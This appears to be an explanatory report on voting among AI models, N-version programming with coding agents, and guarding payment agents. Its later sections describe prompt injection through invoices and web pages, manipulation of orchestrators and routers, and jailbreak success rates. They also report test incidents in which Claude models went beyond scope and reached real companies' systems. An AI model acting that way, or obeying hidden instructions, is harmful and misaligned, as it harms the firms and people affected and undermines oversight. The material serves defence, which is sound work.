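On that test, 20 of the 45 pairs gained. The two strongest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, scored 69.0% and 67.9% alone and 70.8% together with equal weights, because each answered many questions that the other missed. On a second science test, where all ten models scored higher, giving the second model any weight made the same pair worse, and only 11 of the 45 pairs gained at the 60:40 split. On a digital forensics test, in which the models used tools to investigate disk images and network records, only seven pairs gained, and the average pair lost 3.5 points. The gaps between models were much wider on that test, where the best model scored 31.1% and the runner-up 22.4%.

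A group of models can gain more when another model merges their answers than when their votes are counted. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, a 2026 paper, compares mixed groups of proposers (the models that draft answers) with repeated drafts from the single best proposer. The mixed group scored 49.8% against 38.0% in one comparison and 81.2% against 78.6% in another. In the second, 60% of the mixed group's drafts came from one model and 40% from another, neither of which was the single best proposer.

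If a vote were compared with a single answer from the best model, extra computation could explain such a gain. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tests this by running the same multi-round voting procedure on a mixed group and on its best member alone, and attributes the improvement to the differences between the models. Chen similarly found that, among models of matched quality, a group with weakly correlated errors did better than one model used repeatedly.

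Combining models with different designs may help to produce such groups. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a majority vote among three models that judge online shopping data. Two of them are Llama 3 8B, which generates text, and ModernBERT, which only reads it. These two disagreed on 14.2% of the test cases. The rate was 4.1% on tasks where matching words was most useful and 26.8% on more abstract tasks.

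Voting is worth trying when the models are about equally skilled and err on different cases. Suppose three models each make 20 errors in 1,000 payments. Each pair shares eight errors, including five that all three share. A majority vote errs when at least two models do, which happens on (3 × 3) + 5 = 14 payments, 30% fewer than for each model alone. Before relying on such a result, the firm should, as Donghwan Kim advises, choose both the group and the best single model on one set of cases, then compare them on cases it has not used.

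### Voting in a month with a fault

A vote that is slightly less accurate than A in ordinary months can still protect the firm in a bad one. Suppose A has a fault and gets 300 of the month's 1,000 payments wrong. The vote can be wrong only on payments that B or C gets wrong. In the test, at least one of those two was wrong on 56 payments, so the vote would make about 56 errors at most, far below the 150 the firm can survive. A fault in B or C would do even less damage.

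Splitting the payments equally also protects the firm from one model's fault, but it leads to about 30 errors in an ordinary month. Voting leads to between 16 and 32 errors and takes three times as many model calls. Neither policy protects against a serious fault that the models share. If A and B both misread the same 300 payments, they outvote C on every one.

### Disagreement as an alarm

The firm can also use the three answers without counting votes. It can act when the models agree and send the payment to a member of staff when they don't. Assuming that staff always decide correctly, the test results give the following:

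| Policy | Payments sent to staff | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 20 |
| Majority of A, B and C | 0 | 16 to 32 |
| A and B must agree | 30 | 10 |
| A, B and C must agree | 54 | 2 to 10 |

A second model that would add little or nothing as a voter can halve the errors if its disagreement with the first model triggers a review. B's extra mistakes then cause some unnecessary reviews instead of overruling A. The remaining errors are those that every model makes, so joint failures do harm here, whereas they made the majority vote look better when the overlap between each pair of models was held fixed.

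Disagreement among the judges in Kohli's panel flagged most of the majority's errors. On MNLI, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. When at least one dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Reviewing every disputed item would have caught about 250 of the majority's 280 errors but meant checking 68% of the items. Agreement was also much weaker evidence than it appears, because 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

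With more models, disagreement flags more wrong answers, but people also have more answers to check. All 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 Colombian law questions, and all were wrong on five. If a law firm had accepted only unanimous answers, its lawyers would have had to check at least 205 questions, and at most five wrong answers would have got through.

An alarm can also reveal a fault while it is happening. If A suddenly began to misread invoices, the payments firm's staff would receive more than 300 disputed payments that month instead of the usual 54. They might not be able to review them all, but they would know within days that something was wrong. If all three models misread the invoices in the same way, disagreements would not increase and the staff would not get this warning.

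## Building the same software several times with different agents

A firm can also use voting on programs that AI agents write. For example, the payments firm could have three agents separately write the program that converts invoices to text before models A, B and C read them. It could then run every invoice through all three versions and accept a total when at least two versions agree on it. Engineers call this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions.

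In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed having separate teams write the same program from one specification, without consulting each other, in the hope that their mistakes would differ. Hardware engineers already protected machines by installing three copies of a part, so that two working copies could outvote a broken one. Copying a program does not help in the same way, because every copy contains the same mistakes.

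Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether writing several versions of the same software is worthwhile. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used differently written programs in the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

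### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of the method. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program checked whether a set of radar points met 15 conditions, such as whether certain points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, drawn separately for each student so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version.

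They then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. The worst failed 9,656 times.

From each version's failure rate, p_i, Knight and Leveson calculated how often at least two would fail on the same test if their failures were independent:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If the versions fail independently, P(none fails) is the product of all the (1 − p_i), where p_i is the probability that version i fails. On this assumption, about 127 joint failures would be expected in a million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two tests eight versions failed together.

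About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. For example, the program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can be in opposite directions (an angle of 180 degrees) or in the same direction (an angle of zero). More than one student forgot one of these cases. Students from different universities made the same mistakes, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

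Knight and Leveson's result shows that engineers cannot calculate a system's reliability by multiplying the versions' failure rates together. But it concerns one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that the method never works.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Versions can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why with a quantity θ(x), the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. If some inputs are harder than others, the average chance that two separately written versions both fail is

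average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the result if failures are independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose that 99% of the payments firm's documents are ordinary invoices, which every version reads correctly. The other 1% are credit notes, and each version has a 20% chance of misreading any one of them. Each version then fails on 0.2% of documents. Two versions both fail on

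0.01 × 0.2² = 0.04%

of documents, which is 100 times the 0.0004% expected from multiplying their failure rates. A majority vote among three versions fails on about 0.1%. That is half the failure rate of a single version, but independent failures would have reduced it to about 0.001%.

Voting increases the chance of error on any input that more than half of the possible programs would get wrong. If each version had a 60% chance of misreading a credit note, a majority of three would misread it 65% of the time, and more versions would raise that figure further. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the system was most reliable with seven versions and less reliable with more.

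### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulty of each input under methods A and B, the average chance of a joint failure is

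average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other. The two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose half of the firm's difficult documents are credit notes and half are foreign invoices, each making up 0.5% of all documents. Method A programs misread 40% of the credit notes and no foreign invoices, while method B programs do the reverse. Every program still fails on 0.2% of all documents. Two method A programs both fail on 0.08%, but a method A program and a method B program never fail on the same document.

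Real methods are unlikely to be so well matched. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues expect that many of the same inputs will usually still be hard for different methods. They also explain that mixing methods can make a two-out-of-three vote less reliable, even when all the methods are equally good on average. When one correct version is enough, as when either of two programs can shut down a reactor, mixing equally good methods is safer.

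### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Having three agents write a small program costs much less than hiring three teams of programmers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, therefore repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They had 23 models, running in five coding tools, write the program in each of three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the rest produced no usable program or crashed at once.

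On a million further tests, at least two versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This excess looks smaller than the one in 1986 mostly because of a single poor version. That version failed 10,469 times, so its failures would often have coincided with those of other versions by chance, and it contributes about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Among the 13 versions written in Pascal, there were 419 joint failures, compared with fewer than three expected.

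Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that can contain three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 6.

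The same mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several developers' models. Among pairs of faulty versions written in different languages, 81 of 146 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs. The proportion was also 55% (87 of 158) for pairs written with different coding tools, a little lower than the 65% (34 of 52) for pairs written with the same tool.

The researchers then formed every possible group of three from the 48 versions and took a majority vote in each:

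| Failures in a million tests | Single versions | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| 99th percentile | 6,004 | 419 |
| Worst | 10,469 | 419 |

The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. About 31% of the groups of three contain at least two of those versions, which outvote the third even if it is right. These groups account for nearly all of the 131 failures that remain on average after voting. The worst version also failed on about 10,000 other inputs, but voting removed those failures because no other version shared them.

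### One bad version and 27 good ones

Much of the improvement in the average comes from outvoting that one version. Without it, a single version would have failed about 173 times on average and a group of three about 123 times, a reduction of 29% instead of 66%.

The 1986 data show a similar effect. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated that the average single version failed 19 times as often as the average group of three. The ratio fell to 11 when they removed the worst version.

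They were responding to Hatton's *N-version design versus one good version* (1997), which argued that several ordinary versions are a better investment than one excellent version, especially where failure is costly. Hatton expected the advantage of voting to grow as the versions improved. The 1986 data broadly support this, because the ratio eventually rose as Littlewood and colleagues removed more of the poor versions. But in another experiment, with 20 versions running under six sets of conditions, the ratio ranged from about 2 to 64 and tended to be lower where the versions were more reliable. So it is hard to predict whether better coding agents will make voting more or less valuable.

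A firm that can identify a good version may not need a vote. In the 2026 experiment, 27 of the 48 versions had no failures, including every accepted version written with OpenAI's Codex, so voting could not have improved on any of them.

The 200 acceptance tests were too few to identify these versions. A version with the circle mistake had a 92% chance of passing them, and even the worst version had a 12% chance. With 1,000 tests, the worst version would almost certainly have failed, and with 10,000, a version with the circle mistake would have had a 1.5% chance of passing.

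More testing is therefore an easy alternative to voting when the firm knows the right answers and its tests resemble real use. It takes much more work when the firm needs very high reliability. To be 99% confident that a program fails on fewer than one input in 10,000, a firm must run it on about 46,000 representative inputs without a failure, according to Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review.

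### Mixed and uniform groups on 224 problems

The repeated experiment used only one specification and one attempt per combination of tool, model and language. In a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then measured reliability as the share of programs, or voting groups, that passed every remaining test for a problem.

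Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. To separate the effect of diversity from the quality of the programs, the researchers compared this gain with the gain they would expect if the programs failed independently. For example, if independent failures would have raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.93 and voting raised it to 0.90, voting would have achieved 0.40 of the gain expected under independence.

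| Versions in the group | Share of possible gain, same model | Share of possible gain, different models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

In groups of three, each of the 12 models gained more from being combined with other models than with copies of itself. Changing the language helped less, raising the share from 0.37 to 0.44. Changing the instructions hardly mattered, even though one style of instruction called for unconventional solutions.

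Some combinations of models were much better than others. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three versions and 69% with five. Voting among five versions from two weaker models, Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, reduced reliability.

Programs that fail on different tests may still contain the same fault. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same error. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, but not the arrangement of the values on it. A firm that only counts how often its versions fail together on a small set of tests could therefore overestimate how different they are.

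The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. The researchers advise measuring the strongest single model before paying for several versions. They used contest problems, which are unusually well specified, and did not test the largest models available. They expect versions of ordinary software to be no more independent, because vague requirements and complicated dependencies give programmers more opportunities to make the same mistake.

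### Why voting helped programs more than judges

Groups of three programs failed a third as often as single programs, while Kohli's panel of nine judges barely beat its best member on one test and lost to it on the others. The results differ partly because Ron and colleagues compared voting with the average version, not the best one. Kohli's panel also beat its average member, by 4.5 percentage points on the main test. Kohli notes that an earlier study favouring panels also compared them with the average judge. In the programming experiment, voting could at most have tied with the best single version.

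The programs also differed far more in quality than the judges did. On Kohli's main test, the judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, so there was no exceptionally bad judge to outvote. The worst program failed 25 times as often as a typical faulty one, almost always on inputs that the others handled correctly. In such a group, a vote can greatly reduce the tail loss without doing better than a single good program.

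That reduction is valuable to a firm that can't tell which of its versions is the bad one. In a hypothetical example from Littlewood and colleagues, a second version only halves the average failure rate, but it lowers the failure rate that engineers can guarantee with 99% confidence from one in 100 to one in 1,000. This could happen if the better versions shared the same few faults and the worse ones also had faults of their own, much as in the 2026 experiment.

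### Using several versions in a deployment

The payments firm should first have its strongest model write the invoice program and test it on as many past invoices as it can verify. If the program still isn't reliable enough, the firm can add versions written by different models, which is likely to help more than changing the programming language or the instructions. The extra versions make sense only for small parts where a mistake would be costly, such as the code that reads the total and the bank account number.

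The firm can also use the extra versions to find faults before it deploys any of them. It can run thousands of invoices through all three, including ones whose correct totals it doesn't know, and investigate every disagreement. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, about 72% of the groups of three had some versions with the circle mistake and some without it. Comparing their outputs would have exposed the mistake, and a firm could have corrected it instead of relying on a vote.

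Once the program is in use, a disagreement should stop the payment until someone has checked it. Earlier systems with two programs worked similarly. Knight and Leveson report that signals on Swedish railways turned red if the programs gave different results. In the 2026 experiment, the 419 shared failures produced a wrong majority in 5,406 groups, but in 85% of those groups the third version was right. Requiring all three to agree would have raised an alarm in these cases.

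When several versions make the same mistake, the firm should check the specification as well as the programs. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguity in the specification about how to test an angle. Two formulas that are equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different answers near the limit, because the program compared numbers with limited precision. For the circle mistake, the specification was clear enough, but the programs used the wrong geometry. Even so, adding an example with three points almost in a line would probably have helped the agents avoid it.

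An invoice specification might not say whether "1.500" means one and a half or fifteen hundred. Three agents could all make the same wrong guess, and their versions would then agree on the wrong total without raising an alarm. Before any agent starts work, the firm should state the rule for each country, add examples to the tests, and have someone who knows the invoices review the specification. It should also let agents ask questions. In the 1986 experiment, when a student's question revealed a general flaw in the specification, Knight and Leveson sent the answer to every student. Similarly, if one agent asks about "1.500", the firm should correct the specification for every agent, because the problem may affect all the versions.

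## What one compromised agent can do

The shared faults described so far were accidents. A compromised agent can do more damage with a single wrong decision, because an attacker can aim for the largest payment the agent can release.

An agent can come to act against its owner in four main ways. It may read hostile instructions hidden in an invoice, a web page or a message from another agent, which security researchers call prompt injection. A thief may steal the agent's credentials and use them without deceiving the model. Someone may tamper with the model's training data or with an update, which affects every copy. Finally, the model may be misaligned, meaning that its own aims have gone wrong without an attacker's involvement and its behaviour diverges from what people intended. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American policy institute CSIS, notes that the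 most worrying examples of misalignment come from deliberately constructed stress tests, but that researchers can neither fully explain the behaviour nor confidently prevent it.

### Why the most capable agent is the best target

Hard tasks usually require more information and tools. An agent that sorts incoming invoices needs only the invoices. One that settles disputed invoices may also need the contracts, the emails, the supplier's bank details and the authority to release payment. Tomašev and colleagues observe that tasks requiring a lot of context expose more private information, and that those requiring little can go to less trusted agents. If a firm gives its disputes to the strongest model, that model gets the widest permissions, even if nobody meant to concentrate them.

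An agent with wide permissions also needs a strong model. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, explain that an agent with many tools has to understand and compare all of them, which takes a highly capable model. Citing earlier work, they add that higher capability increases the chance of misaligned behaviour. They describe two alternatives that don't require one agent to hold every tool. Each software provider can supply an agent for its own tools, or an orchestrator can divide the steps among specialised workers. However, they warn that agents are much easier to manipulate than a model on its own, because an agent has many parts and a defect in one can affect the rest.

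The expected loss from a compromise is its probability multiplied by the amount an attacker could take through the agent. Suppose the disputes agent can release $5 million and has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, while the sorting agent can misdirect $20,000 and has a 5% chance. The expected annual loss is $50,000 for the disputes agent and $1,000 for the sorting agent. The stronger agent is one-fifth as likely to be compromised, but its expected loss is 50 times as large, which makes it the more attractive target.

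### Orchestrators and routers

An orchestrator may be unable to release a payment itself, but it instructs agents that can. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested how agents respond to an apparent authority. In its simulations, once one agent appeared to have higher status, the agents after it consistently abandoned plans that met the required standards and adopted that agent's position. In several cases the later safeguards failed because the agents no longer weighed the evidence for themselves. The simulations were designed to bring out such failures, so they do not show how often these would occur in a real firm.

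Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term from management theory, for the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. For current models, this includes almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. If an orchestrator tells a worker to pay a new account and the worker passes the instruction to a payment agent, both might comply without asking why the account changed. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents learn to challenge requests that are permitted but suspicious in context.

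An attacker may be able to influence an orchestrator without breaking into it. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested systems whose workers read hostile web content. When the agents ran on GPT-4o, the systems executed the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. The attacks could succeed even when the individual agents resisted manipulation and refused harmful requests, so testing each agent separately would not have revealed the danger.

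A router has no authority over payments, but it decides which model handles each one. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three harms from manipulated routing. An attacker can send easy requests to an expensive model, difficult requests to a weak one, or harmful requests to a model with poor safeguards. The four routers tested, which chose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mixtral 8x7B, were all vulnerable, especially to attacks that raised costs. One router, based on a Llama model, sent the request to the expensive model in 100% of attacks on nearly every set of questions. Such an attack also makes the firm more dependent on its strongest model.

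Zhang and colleagues built a detector that caught more than 99% of the attacks they tried and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal requests. For the payments firm, that would mean fewer than 25 false alarms per 1,000 normal payments. The detector may do less well against new attacks designed to avoid it.

### When three models are safer than one

Suppose each of the firm's three models has a 2% chance of compromise in a year. If model A alone can release payments, the chance that an attacker gains control of them is 2%. If the firm adds B and C and allows each of the three to release any payment, the attacker needs only one of them:

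1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

A firm could create this risk by accident, for example by giving two backup models permanent payment credentials in case A becomes unavailable. If two of the three models must instead approve each payment, the attacker needs at least two:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

So the same three models can almost triple the risk or reduce it by 94%, depending on how the firm arranges their authority.

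The calculation assumes that compromises are separate. Suppose instead, as in the beta-factor model, that 30% of them strike all three models together. Each model's 2% then consists of 0.6% for a common compromise and 1.4% for one of its own. With two approvals required, the risk is

0.6% + (3 × 0.014² × 0.986 + 0.014³) ≈ 0.6% + 0.06% ≈ 0.66%

The firm could also divide the authority, so that each model can release only a third of the payments by value. The table shows the yearly chance that an attacker controls at least some payments, and the chance that the attacker controls all of them:

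| Arrangement | Some, if separate | All, if separate | Some, if 30% common | All, if 30% common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Three models, each with full authority | 5.9% | 5.9% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Three models, each with a third | 5.9% | 0.0008% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.66% | 0.66% |

Dividing the authority makes a compromise more likely but smaller. An attacker would control 2% of payments on average, the same as with one model. If the firm could survive losing control of a third of its payments but not two thirds, and the models were compromised independently, its risk of ruin would be 0.12%, the same as when two models must agree. But if a single stolen payment would ruin the firm, dividing the authority would raise the risk from 2% to 5.9%.

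If each model's credentials work for every supplier, an attacker who controls the router can bypass the division of suppliers among models by sending every invoice to one compromised model. The firm should therefore give each model credentials that work only for its own suppliers.

Requiring all three models to agree would further lower the chance of a fraudulent release if the models are compromised independently, but any one compromised model could then block every payment. If two of the three approvals are enough, one compromised model cannot release or block a payment by itself.

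How often a compromise affects all three models depends on the type of attack. A tampered update from one developer would probably affect only that developer's models. A stolen password could affect all three if they share an account. Hidden instructions are harder to judge because all three models read the same invoice. If every compromise affects all three, requiring two approvals leaves the risk at 2%, the same as with one model.

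### The software monoculture debate

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six other security experts made a similar argument about operating systems. They warned that because most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's software, they were vulnerable to the same viruses and worms at the same time. They compared this to a monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

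Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, replied that the value of diversity depends on the attack. They distinguished three types:

| Type of attack | What it exploits | Effect of using different systems |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Systems that someone has set up badly | Often harmful, because staff have more systems to set up correctly |
| Technology | Errors in a program's design or code | Helpful, because an attack on one program may not work on another |
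| Trust | Access that a person or system legitimately holds | Little or none |

Birman and Schneider favoured running copies of one well-managed system and automatically varying their internal details, such as where each copy stores its data in memory. An attack that relied on those details would fail on most copies, and staff would still maintain only one product.

Their distinction carries over to AI agents fairly well. A firm with three models has three sets of permissions to get right. A second model helps if an attack depends on a peculiarity of the first, but not if a criminal sends a false change of bank details from a supplier's real email account. Unlike operating systems, AI models all follow instructions in ordinary language, which gives them another shared weakness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition with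 1.8 million attempted attacks on AI agents. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so 30% may underestimate the common share for hidden instructions.

Varying a program's internal details also has no proven equivalent for AI. Giving copies of one small model different roles made their errors less alike in Begin and colleagues' test, but rewording the instructions hardly helped in Nogueira and colleagues' study of programs. Both studies measured ordinary mistakes, so a firm should not assume that reworded instructions will protect copies of a model from a deliberate attack.

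### Copies with the same aims

If a model is misaligned, every copy of it is too, because the copies share the same weights. Starting a fresh instance for each payment doesn't change the weights, and a firm that uses one copy to check another may gain little.

A tendency to misbehave in only some runs can still be dangerous when a firm uses many copies of a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary office work. At the rate in this test, if runs are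 independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one of ten copies will exceed its scope. A majority of three copies would do so 11% of the time, compared with 21% for one copy.

A vote would help less if something in the task triggered the behaviour, because every copy would see the same trigger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes such context-dependent misalignment from pervasive misalignment, which is not confined to particular circumstances. It judges safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from context-dependent misalignment but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment. This ordering makes sense because a firm could not rely on copies of a pervasively misaligned model to monitor one another. The report considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely but acknowledges that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly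 with scale. A good record with one model is therefore weaker evidence about its larger successor.

### When safety rests on limited capability

METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, examined Anthropic's case in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) shared Anthropic's conclusion, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed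 nothing.

Limited capability becomes a weaker reason for reassurance with each new model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on it in part. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible, although it found parts of the argument weak. By August, Anthropic had raised its own rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

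When a firm always gives high-stakes work to the most capable model, each upgrade moves that work to the model whose limited abilities would do the least to prevent harm if it were compromised. CNAS (2026), an American defence research institute, similarly predicts that as military AI improves, the main limit on what it can do will shift from its capability to whether people can trust it not to be compromised or misaligned.

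The word "low" also refers to the risk of catastrophe, not to a firm's losses. A model may be too limited to escape its developer's control and still be able to misdirect a payment, because the firm has already given it the credentials and the bank connection. The firm also can't easily find out which model has the best aims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

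### Whether stronger models resist manipulation better

A weaker model is not necessarily safer, because a stronger one may recognise a suspicious instruction that the weaker one would follow. On 250 harmful prompts used by Zhang and colleagues, some of them disguised, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 10.4% of the time and Mixtral 76% of the time. Those models are now old, and refusing a harmful request from a user is a different skill from ignoring instructions in a document.

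Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that a single attempt to attack the model with hidden instructions succeeded 4.7% of the time, a lower rate than for the competing models tested. But when attackers had 100 attempts, they succeeded in 63% of cases. An attacker could make that many attempts by sending the firm 100 invoices containing hidden instructions.

Zou and colleagues found only a limited correlation between a model's resistance to attack and its size or capability. In their tests of 19 models, nearly all performed most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. The firm should therefore measure resistance directly, as it does accuracy, rather than assume that its most accurate model is also the most resistant.

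Large differences in resistance would change the case for voting. Suppose A has a 2% chance of compromise, B and C each have a chance x, and compromises are separate. The chance that at least two are compromised is

0.04x + 0.96x²

The vote's chance of compromise equals A's own 2% when x is 12.5%. If B and C are more vulnerable than that, the vote is more likely to be compromised than A alone. At 20% each, the vote has a 4.6% chance of compromise. The firm can avoid this by requiring every payment to be approved by A and by either B or C. The attacker must then compromise A, so the risk can't exceed 2%. However, a compromised or unavailable A can then block every payment.

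### Permission limits

The most dependable protection is a limit that applies whatever the model decides. Reid and colleagues describe an agent's harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions and can hold an action until someone approves it. A limit set in the harness, or better still at the bank, works the same way for models A, B and C.

Telling an agent about a limit is not enough to enforce it. In Huang and colleagues' simulations of agents competing for resources, warnings that the environment did not enforce often failed to stop agents from exploiting the rules. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had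 connected them to the internet. Blocking the connection would have prevented the harm regardless of what the models believed or intended.

For the payments firm, suitable limits might include:

- The agent can pay only accounts that a member of staff has approved, and it cannot add to the list.
- It can send at most $20,000 in one payment and $100,000 in a day. Only staff can change these caps.
- Its credentials work for one task and then expire.
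- The agent that reads invoices cannot release money. It passes on only the amount, the invoice number and the supplier's number.
- The bank holds transfers until the next day, so that staff can cancel them.

The last limit allows a few hours to undo an otherwise irreversible action. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend stricter barriers for irreversible tasks. Separating the agent that reads from the agent that pays also limits what hidden instructions can do, since the short list of numbers passed between them leaves little room for such instructions. Hidden instructions could still change the amount, so the payment program should compare it with the original order.

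These limits add work for staff. If 50 of the month's 1,000 payments exceed the cap, staff have 50 extra decisions to make. If the cap is so low that 600 exceed it, staff may approve them without looking. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can overwhelm human oversight faster than people can intervene. They also point out that a firm loses unilateral control when its agents deal with those of other organisations. The firm can't limit what a supplier's agent may do, but it can limit which of that agent's requests its own agents will carry out.

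Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another disclosure, about unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The payments firm should regularly attempt a harmless transfer above the cap, and one to an unapproved account, to check that the system refuses both.

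Limits like these can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose that a compromised agent without limits could send $10 million out of the firm, and that the strong model has a 2% chance of being compromised each year and a weaker one 10%. The expected yearly losses are $200,000 and $1 million. If transfers are capped at $100,000 a day and staff notice the theft within a day, the expected losses fall to $2,000 and $10,000. The weaker model with the cap then has one-twentieth the expected loss of the stronger model without it.

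## Losing access to the strongest model

A firm can also lose access to its strongest model without an attack or a technical fault. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, it switched off both models for every customer.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

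On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using two of the company's models. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

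The government was worried about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. The administration had earlier tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, an official told the news site Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026), but customers had no such warning.

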